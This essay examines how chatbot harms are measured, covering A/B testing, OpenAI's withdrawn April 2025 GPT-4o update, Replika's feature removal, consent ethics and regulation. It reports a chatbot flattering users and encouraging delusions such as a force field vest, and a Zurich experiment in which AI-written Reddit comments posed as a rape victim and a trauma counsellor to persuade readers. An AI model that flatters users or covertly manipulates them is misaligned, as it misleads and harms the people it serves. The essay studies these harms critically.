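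OpenAI's tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. Companion chatbot companies pay particular attention to use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on the companion platform Chai. The researchers trained a scoring model on signals from users' behaviour and used it to reject replies that seemed unlikely to hold people's interest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%, but these figures don't measure whether users were better off.

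*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, defines engagement as the share of users in each group who are chatting around a given time, and divides the new version's share by the old version's. If 120 of 1,000 users with the new version are chatting on the tenth evening, compared with 100 of 1,000 with the old one, the ratio is 1.2. The paper's reasoning is that good conversations keep users for longer. But the ratio would also rise if the new version kept lonely users up until four in the morning.

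The great advantage of these tests is their size. With 10,000 people per arm, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

By the same formula, the smallest difference the OpenAI and MIT trial could detect was 0.22 standard deviations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1% of them would have been 500,000 people. A trial with two arms of that size could detect a difference of 0.006 standard deviations, which is far too small to worry about.

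A/B tests are also more realistic than academic trials. Users choose what to chat about and for how long, receive no payment, and can't guess the purpose of a test they don't know they are in. The tests include heavy users and people in crisis, whom trials of paid volunteers mostly miss. The company also records everyone's use, so people who lose interest remain in the data as users who did not return.

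### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had A/B tested the update it withdrew in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes separately can't reveal this kind of interaction.

One of the changes affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model is scored on its replies and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened its main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

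*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

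OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new version in what it calls a "vibe check". Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team's discussion never became a formal objection.

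None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few employees. It released HH because the users who had tried it responded well, and has since said this was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Complaints followed immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

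After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Withdrawing HH therefore made ChatGPT less sycophantic but did not restore what users had in February.

### Why the A/B test did not reveal the problem

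An A/B test estimates the average treatment effect on whatever the company records, so it can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, however many people take part. OpenAI later acknowledged this problem, writing that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

A company that judges a new chatbot version by return visits can count harm as success. Suppose it gives 1,000 people the old version and another 1,000 the new one, and 30 more users a day return to the new version. Ten of them return because it solves their spreadsheet problems, and the other 20 because they now tell it about their day instead of phoning a friend. The company can't tell these two groups apart from the number of return visits alone.

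Ratings have a similar weakness, which is worse for sycophancy than for most other faults. Users often notice when a recipe fails or a program crashes. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user whom ChatGPT persuaded that he could build a force field vest, and someone in that position is likely to click thumbs-up. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and people also preferred such replies in single-conversation experiments.

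The test users liked HH but the public complained, perhaps because the people who complained online, OpenAI's most vocal users, were not typical. Most people might mildly prefer a flattering chatbot while a minority can't stand it, and the average preference would not show how strongly that minority objects. A side-by-side comparison also covers only one reply, and praise that is pleasant once may be irritating by the twentieth message.

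Companies usually compare a new version with the current default. If OpenAI did this with HH, it compared HH with GG, and no measure, not even a perfect questionnaire on well-being, would have shown a harm that both versions caused equally.

OpenAI could have detected that HH was more sycophantic without asking users anything, by comparing the two versions' replies to identical messages or by running its classifiers on conversations from both arms. It would still have needed to measure something about the users to learn whether the sycophancy harmed them.

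### Held-back groups and staggered releases

An A/B test normally ends when the company releases the winning version to everyone, because that leaves no comparison group. A company can prolong the comparison by keeping a random group of users on the old version. If OpenAI had done this with 0.1% of its users, about 500,000 people, for six months, it could have compared them with everyone else long after the novelty of the update had worn off.

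A held-back group can also reveal the combined effect of several updates, each too small to cause concern on its own. If OpenAI had kept a group on the version from before March 2025, it could have tested whether GG was harmful as well as HH. But the company has to keep an old model running, and the held-back users miss any improvements, including safety fixes.

Staggering a release is an easier way to run a live test. If a random half of users get the new version in March and the rest get it in April, the company can compare the two halves throughout March. The comparison ends when the second half switches, so it can't detect harms that take longer than a month to develop. OpenAI's two-day release in April 2025 was much too fast for such a comparison.

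Companies already stagger some releases for practical reasons. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral moved its users to a new version of its chatbot in phases, starting on September 14, 2026. The researchers had been asking the chatbot the same political questions every day. Their account switched on September 27, and the most visible change in the interface was a renamed option. The average length of the chatbot's comments on presidential actions rose from 30.8 to 89.5, and its stated confidence fell by more than a quarter.

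For about two weeks, some Mistral users had a noticeably more cautious chatbot than others. If the company chose at random which users to move first, it could compare the two groups as in a randomized trial. But if it started with its keenest customers, the groups would have differed even without the change in chatbot.

### Surveys in an A/B test and who answers them

The simplest way to measure harm in an A/B test is to survey users. A company could invite a random sample from each arm to answer the same questions about loneliness or dependence that academics use. OpenAI has surveyed its users before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its researchers analysed responses from more than 4,000 of them in late 2024.

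Surveys in apps can mislead because most people ignore them, and the version a user has may affect whether they answer. In an invented example, a new version raises the share of distressed users from 10% to 12%, but it also makes contented users more likely to answer the survey and distressed users less likely.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are distressed | 10% | 12% |
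| Distressed users who reply | 5% | 4% |
| Other users who reply | 5% | 6% |
| Distressed users among those who reply | 10% | 8.3% |

For the new version, the last figure is (12% × 4%) ÷ (12% × 4% + 88% × 6%) = 8.3%. Judging by the survey, the new version would appear to reduce distress when it actually increases it.

A larger survey would only make the mistake more convincing. If the company invited 100,000 people from each arm, it would receive about 5,000 and 5,760 replies, and chance alone would produce such a wide gap in distress rates in only about 3 surveys out of 1,000. The bias is less serious when the chatbot version doesn't affect who replies. If 4% of distressed users and 6% of others replied in both arms, the survey would find distress rates of 6.9% and 8.3%, both too low but in the right order.

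A better method is for the company to ask users whether they will answer a short survey every month, then randomly assign a version of the chatbot to each user who agrees. The volunteers may differ from other users, but those in each group are alike, so the comparison between versions is fair. Dropout could still bias it, as in other long trials.

### Natural experiments from releases and removals

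Outsiders can't assign ChatGPT users to different versions, but they can study what happens when a company changes its product for reasons unrelated to any one user. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Because users aren't randomly assigned, researchers have to make an assumption about what would have happened without the change.

In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic roleplay, without warning users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from that January and February in Reddit forums about Replika. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) before February 3 to 0.65% (63 posts) afterwards.

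To allow for seasonal changes in mood, they compared the share of negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 and 2023. This is a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected one:

(change in 2023) − (change in 2022) = 0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

Negative posts therefore rose by 12 percentage points more than expected from the previous year's pattern. The calculation assumes that without the removal, 2023 would have followed the same course as 2022. It might not have, because on February 3 the Italian data protection authority also ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and news of the order could have upset users too.

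The people posting may also have changed. Posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and upset users had the most reason to write, so distress could have risen more in the posts than among users. However, when the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles and 32 blamed them on changes in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the forum data can't establish causation. In a follow-up experiment, they randomly assigned 499 users of companion apps to imagine either an update that made their companion cold or one that changed nothing. Random assignment addresses the causation problem, but the experiment measured reactions to an imagined update rather than a real one.

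*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method, an interrupted time series, to 19 changes on companion and chatbot platforms, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. The method extends the trend from the 90 days before each change and estimates any jump away from it. For example, if a rising trend put the share of anxious posts at 4.9% on the day of the change, but the actual share was 5.4%, the estimated jump would be half a percentage point. To account for outside events, the model also uses posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

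On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped immediately after a change. However, the way Do and colleagues chose the changes inflates this result. They included a change only if it removed access to a companion altogether or drew a documented negative reaction from users. This left out updates that nobody minded, so the average doesn't describe updates in general.

Their full list of 30 changes includes the sycophantic update of April 2025 and the removal of GPT-4o that August. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at the same time as it removed GPT-4o, so a jump in distress could come from losing the old model, disliking the new one or both. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarizes later work in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts about the Replika removal and the launch of GPT-5. The Replika removal drew the stronger reactions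 of loss, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, which ended the natural experiment. From then on, people using GPT-4o had chosen it, so comparing them with GPT-5 users would bring back selection bias. The protesters were not a representative sample of users either. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of the campaign in which Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed posts from 381 accounts over nine days.

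Removing a chatbot also tests something different from this field's trials, which measure whether chatbot behaviours harm users. Grief at losing a chatbot shows that people were attached to it, but doesn't show that having it was bad for them, since people also grieve for things that did them good.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing suggests that something about GPT-4o encouraged emotional use. But the analysis allowed trends to change direction only at the dates of 12 major releases, so a rise with another cause would also appear to begin at a release. Dai and colleagues note that a causal reading requires strong assumptions. People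 also post about what seems new or moving to them, which may not be what they use ChatGPT for most.

A comparison between countries can be more convincing. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, comparing those in Italy with those in France or Portugal. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares countries with and without a new AI writing tool. Both assume that the countries would have changed in parallel without the ban or the tool. Neither measures harm to users, but the Italian comparison would have worked equally well for studying loneliness if someone had surveyed people in Italy and a comparison country before and during the ban.

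In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who started using companion chatbots. They had no change in a model to use as a natural experiment, so they matched the new users with similar people. They found mixed effects, including more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts among the new users. Matching can't remove confounding from unrecorded differences between the groups.

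### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's two statements on the April update remain unusually informative. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail in the second. In it, OpenAI disclosed that its pre-release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Volunteers may notice faults, but they are not a random sample, so their reactions can't replace a comparison between arms.

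The statement omits all of the A/B test's numbers, including how many people tried HH, for how long, and how much more often they returned. Even the finding about daily return visits came from employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The published figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused these signs. Publishing the same percentages for each arm of an A/B test would be more useful, although differences between such small percentages are hard to detect.

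Return visits still mattered to OpenAI after the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

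### What regulators have asked for

On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged and returning. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) says it also demands records on sycophancy, internal policies and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond constructively and already had measures to protect its customers, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

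These categories could well include the results of the April 2025 tests. But a subpoena gives documents to investigators, not the public, and can only produce measurements that the company made. If OpenAI never asked test users about loneliness, no legal demand will reveal how HH affected their loneliness.

### Private results and outside access

OpenAI did not explain in its statements why it withheld the numbers, but several reasons are plausible. Rivals could learn from them which changes bring users back. Detailed records could expose private conversations. Publishing evidence of harm could help people suing the company, which was facing five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. A company that runs hundreds of tests will also find apparent harm in some of them by chance, and journalists might report those results as real harm.

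Most of these concerns apply less to aggregate results than to raw data. The average loneliness score in each arm of a test identifies no users and reveals little about how the company trained the model, and publishing it six months late would make it less useful to competitors. Preregistering each test would make chance findings easier to recognize. Legal risk is the hardest objection to answer, because it gives companies an incentive not to look for harm. A rule requiring every large company to measure the same few outcomes would at least remove that incentive.

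Outsiders currently have much weaker evidence. Dai and colleagues say that reliable data on chatbot use are scarce, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Even so, they calculate that their method could have detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. Outside access might not have stopped the April release, since OpenAI went ahead even though some of its staff had noticed the problem, but it would have let outsiders challenge the positive test results.

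Companies could give independent researchers access without handing over conversations. The researchers would choose a few survey questions and register them in advance. The company would recruit users before assigning them chatbot versions, ask them the questions, and give the researchers the totals for each version. The researchers would publish every result, including any the company would rather leave out.

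## Consent and the ethics of assigning people to a harmful chatbot

A company that recruits users before assigning them a chatbot lets them refuse, but someone still has to decide whether to offer them a version that may be bad for them. Stronger reasons to suspect a behaviour make a trial of it more useful, but they also make it harder to justify giving anyone the suspect version. A month-long trial of flattery would waste money if nobody thought flattery did harm, but if everybody knew that it drove people away from their friends, researchers would be knowingly doing that to several hundred volunteers.

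### Equipoise and sycophancy

Medical researchers approach this problem through equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for the people in it. A doctor who doesn't know whether surgery or tablets work better doesn't wrong her patient by choosing between them at random. Under a common version of the principle, she may suspect that one works better, as long as well-informed experts disagree.

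Whether equipoise still holds for sycophancy depends on the outcome. Batista and Griffiths' number game left little doubt that one-sided evidence makes the truth harder to find. The effects on loneliness and friendship are less clear. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, sycophancy had only small effects on people's social lives, and people felt better after sycophantic conversations. An informed adviser could not confidently tell an average adult which arm to avoid based on those outcomes.

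Agreement among experts is also weak evidence that the question is settled. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed experts, most of whom expected sycophantic advice to drive people's choices further apart, but it did not.

Equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better, clearly does not exist for some people. If a man has begun to believe he can build a force field vest, nobody who understood the situation would be unsure whether a chatbot should encourage or question him. A trial can therefore be acceptable for most adults but unacceptable for a few.

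Equipoise may also be too strict a test. It suits patients, who join a trial hoping for treatment. Ethics committees let sleep researchers keep healthy volunteers awake all night, even though this impairs their concentration, because the harm is brief and the volunteers agree to it. The same reasons could justify a trial of sycophancy if its harms were as easy to reverse, but a volunteer who leaves her husband after a chatbot applauds her plan may be unable to undo the decision.

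### OpenAI's view of consent and its trial's safeguards

Phang and colleagues write that ChatGPT users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, particularly if the researchers are looking for psychological harm. They give this as one reason for running a separate trial with MIT instead of experimenting on the live platform.

If a company needs permission only when it studies well-being, as their principle implies, it can avoid asking by not measuring loneliness. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the version it withdrew in April 2025, changed how warmly ChatGPT responded to people, but the company recorded ratings and return visits, so the test may not have counted as an experiment on well-being. A better rule would require permission based on how the versions might affect people, regardless of what the company records.

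OpenAI and MIT obtained approval for the 28-day trial from an institutional review board, a committee that examines research on people before it starts. Fang and colleagues report that all participants were adults and explicitly consented to the researchers' use of their conversations and individual data. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The researchers set no upper limit on use, but they checked daily for extreme use and saw none.

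These precautions are sensible, but the amount of daily use is a poor sign of harm, because someone could become convinced of a delusion in twenty minutes a day. The researchers were already collecting weekly loneliness and dependence scores, and a sharp rise in either would have been a better reason to contact a participant.

The safeguards may also have affected the results. Everyone received the same list of support services. If people assigned a more harmful chatbot used those services more, the trial would understate the harm. Seeing the list after every survey could also lead participants to guess that the researchers were worried about their mental health.

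Telling participants everything before they consent could distort the results, because a participant who knows that her chatbot has been told to flatter her will probably discount its praise. Researchers could instead tell everyone that they will get one of several versions, that some versions may agree with them more than is good for them, and that they will find out at the end which one they had. Participants would then accept the risk without knowing their version. They would still be more alert to flattery than ordinary users are, so the trial might underestimate its effect.

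Some researchers go further and disguise a study's purpose until it is over. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who argue that some questions require this, but that participants must still know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data. Two well-known experiments did not meet that standard.

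### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Two comparison groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

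When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.02). Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so this was one fewer positive word for every five people.

The tiny effect is a weak defence, because nobody knew how large it would be until the experiment was over. An average this small could also hide a larger effect on a few people. The only eligibility criterion the paper mentions is that participants viewed Facebook in English, which would not have excluded depressed users or fifteen-year-olds.

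Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, did not review the experiment under its rules for research on people because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints in the outcry that followed were that participants had not given real consent and that the study had not received meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

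Clicking "agree" on a general policy can't count as informed consent to an experiment that the policy doesn't describe. Asking for real consent might have been affordable, too. Detecting a d of 0.02 with 80% power takes about

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 39,200 people per arm

and Facebook had about 155,000. It could have invited volunteers and managed with a quarter as many, although people who knew about the experiment might have watched their own moods more closely.

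### The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Writers who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes three arms. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guesses at the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on up to 100 of the writer's earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

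The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its moderators told members about the experiment only in April 2025. The accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure none was harmful, and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible. They had also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

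It is unclear who was responsible. The team wrote in its summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

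In its first response, which the moderators published, the university said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the findings important enough to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish, and the ethics committee announced stricter reviews, including consulting online communities in advance.

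The experiment also produced less knowledge than its headline results suggest. The AI comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments, but the team did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. It also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had disappeared from the forum, and some writers may have deleted theirs in response to the AI's comment. Profiling was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made no detectable difference. Comments earned deltas 18.0% of the time with it and 16.8% without it. With roughly 160 posts per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more. Dominique Sprumont, who presides over a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that bad science is unethical.

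Some of the harm fell on people outside the experiment. According to Retraction Watch, Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert argued that members may no longer trust that they are debating with people. Consent from each writer would not have protected everyone else who read the comments.

### Releasing an untested version to everyone

Defenders of unannounced tests point out that companies routinely change their products without asking users. Releasing a change to every user is also an experiment, but the company learns little from it because there is no comparison group. If an update harms one user in 10,000, releasing it to 500 million people harms 50,000. Testing it first on 1% of them would harm about 500, and could prevent the rest of the harm if the company measured the right outcome.

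*Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) argues that organizations with captive audiences, such as businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn what their policies do. Meyer and her colleagues also tested how the public sees such experiments, in 16 studies with 5,873 people, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Each participant judged one of three plans: giving everyone policy A, giving everyone policy B, or randomly assigning people to A or B to see which worked better. People rated the experiment as less appropriate than the two policies on average, even though neither policy was objectionable.

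This seemingly irrational result is disputed. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, re-examined seven of the nine scenarios and found that the aversion disappeared when they corrected a problem in the statistical analysis. Their own research suggests that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. Objections to the conditions could be mistaken for a dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of people object to a warm chatbot and a different 30% object to a plain one. Either version alone would draw objections from 30%, but a test of both would draw them from 60%, even if nobody minded the random assignment.

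Even if Meyer and her colleagues are right about public opinion, their argument justifies only some experiments. It applies to policies that people would accept if each were introduced on its own, and a chatbot that researchers suspect of harming its users isn't one of them. They also defend random assignment rather than secrecy. If it is wrong to release a risky update without warning, testing it on 1% of users without warning is wrong for the same reason, though less serious.

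The argument works best when users would have received the new version anyway. If a company staggers a release it had already planned, the test exposes nobody to anything extra. The argument would not justify building an especially flattering chatbot purely for research. It also doesn't justify the Zurich team's experiment, which put an invented trauma counsellor on a forum where it would not otherwise have appeared. Facebook's case is less clear because the company was always adjusting which posts people saw, but it might not otherwise have hidden the cheerful ones.

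### Reducing a behaviour instead of increasing it

Researchers can avoid making any chatbot worse by comparing the default product with a less sycophantic version. The OpenAI and MIT trial instead gave one group a voice that Phang and colleagues describe as more engaging than ChatGPT's default, and another group a neutral voice they describe as more distant. The first group therefore received more of the suspect behaviour than ordinary users did.

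A trial that only reduces a behaviour protects people best if it recruits those who already use the product, because giving the default version to someone who has never had a companion chatbot still introduces a risk. Reducing a behaviour isn't always safer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards.

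A trial that stops at the chatbot's default behaviour covers only part of the range, and would have missed the peak in attachment that Kirk and colleagues found at moderate warmth. Its arms also differ less, which makes effects harder to detect. If the full range from neutral to highly sycophantic produces a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and the range up to the default produces half of that, the trial needs about 1,570 people per arm instead of 390.

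### Short exposure and stopping rules

Researchers can also limit how long people use the version they suspect is harmful. Ten minutes of flattery is unlikely to ruin a friendship, but it can't show whether flattery erodes friendships over months. A two-week trial would have missed most of the rise in sadness that Kirk and colleagues observed. As a compromise, researchers could start with a small group for a few days and extend the exposure only if nothing alarming happens. Exposure can continue after a trial ends, though, and some of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were still using Replika a month later.

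A stopping rule states in advance what would make researchers withdraw a participant or end the whole trial. If a participant's depression score crosses a set threshold and the researchers switch off his chatbot, they should keep surveying him and count him in his original arm, as in any intention-to-treat analysis. The estimate of harm will still be too low because his exposure ended early, but this bias is acceptable.

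Ending the whole trial early risks acting on a false alarm. If researchers compare the arms every week for four weeks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 13%. They can set a stricter threshold for each check, but then real harm has to be larger or last longer before they stop. Trials that end early because of a large difference also tend to exaggerate it, since a difference is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has inflated it.

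### Debriefing

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants at the end of a study what it was about and which version of the chatbot they used. Someone whose chatbot praised his plan to quit his job can then reconsider. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a review of research methods, suggests debriefing participants in sensitive experiments when advance disclosure would distort the results. It also suggests running these experiments on a website the researcher controls.

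Debriefing participants after the last survey does not affect the main results. But researchers who want to know whether harm persists for another three months must either leave people uninformed for that long or accept a follow-up that measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the debriefing. They could debrief a random half immediately and the other half later, which would show whether debriefing works but leave the second half believing the flattery for longer. Debriefing at either time would also be too late for a participant who had already resigned from their job.

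### Leaving out minors and people in crisis

The simplest protection is to exclude the people most likely to be harmed, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did with minors. Its results therefore don't directly show how chatbots affect teenagers. Screening out people in crisis removes many of those for whom a chatbot's agreement might matter most, and low average harm among everyone else doesn't show that the excluded people would be safe. Screening also can't exclude someone who is well when the trial begins but may be in crisis by the third week.

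Researchers can still study these groups by testing protections instead of risks. With consent from teenagers and their parents, a trial could compare the chatbot they already use with a version that flatters less and more often suggests talking to someone they trust. This would show whether these changes help, but not how much harm a more flattering version would do. Parents who agree may also supervise their children more closely than most.

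### The rules in the United States

In late 2026, the Common Rule is still the main set of American rules for this kind of research. These federal regulations cover research funded by most federal agencies, and many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. The regulations generally require review and informed consent, but a review board can waive consent for low-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part can be exempt. Many single-conversation experiments could qualify, but a month-long experiment with a chatbot that researchers suspect of causing dependence would be much less likely to.

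These regulations mostly don't cover companies that pay for their own research. Verma noted in 2014 that Facebook had no obligation to follow them, and a major revision that took effect in 2018 didn't change this. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't generally require consent to an A/B test. The rules are stricter for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, because clinical studies of medical devices need consent and ethics review even when a company pays for them.

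Academics who work with a company may not be fully covered by either system. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, a study of vaccination advertisements, used Meta's A/B testing platform. The University of Texas at Austin's review board exempted it, and the researchers did not seek consent because they saw only totals. Seeing only totals protects people's privacy but not their well-being, since a flattering chatbot could harm its users just as much if the researchers never learned their names.

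It can also be hard to say when a product test becomes research. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, which compares company tests with medical trials, notes that random assignment alone may not turn an evaluation of minor changes into research. That is reasonable for a change to a button's colour, but changing how a chatbot responds to a grieving user is not minor.

### The rules in the European Union

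No single EU law requires ethics review for all behavioural research. Universities follow national laws and their own committees, and projects with EU research funding must also pass an ethics check.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both universities and companies. Anyone who collects information about a person's health, ethnicity or political opinions needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as certain kinds of scientific research. A company therefore faces stricter requirements if it asks users about their mental health than if it only counts their return visits, which it can often justify on broader grounds such as its legitimate interests. Switzerland has its own data protection law, and Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users.

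Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Giving live users a chatbot built to manipulate them into a harmful decision could therefore be illegal, though the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary flattery. The Act also requires consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but a general chatbot usually isn't one.

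Journals can impose conditions that the law does not. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the Facebook study, requires researchers to follow the Common Rule. Its editors still accepted the paper because the rule did not prevent academics from using data that Facebook had already collected. Journals could close this gap by also requiring company partners to provide evidence of participants' consent, but this would not affect the many tests that companies never submit for publication.

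## Harms that are too rare, slow or widespread for a trial

The academic trials of chatbot harm described so far lasted about a month at most, and the largest had about 2,000 participants. Psychosis and suicide are rare enough that a trial of this size would probably not include a case. Other harms may take years to develop, or may affect people who never use a chatbot.

### How many people a trial of a rare harm needs

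Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of a neutral chatbot has a psychotic episode within a month, and that a sycophantic version raises this to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that is

7.84 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

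The whole trial would need 470,000 participants. Paying each of them $100, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, would cost $47 million. Detecting even a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 in 10,000, would take roughly 11,000 people per arm.

A small trial in which nobody has an episode is not very reassuring. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n people has an episode is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no cases among 1,000 people is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

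OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 120,000 cases, and 3 in 1,000 would mean 3.6 million. The rule of three also assumes that researchers know what happened to every participant, but someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may well stop answering surveys.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

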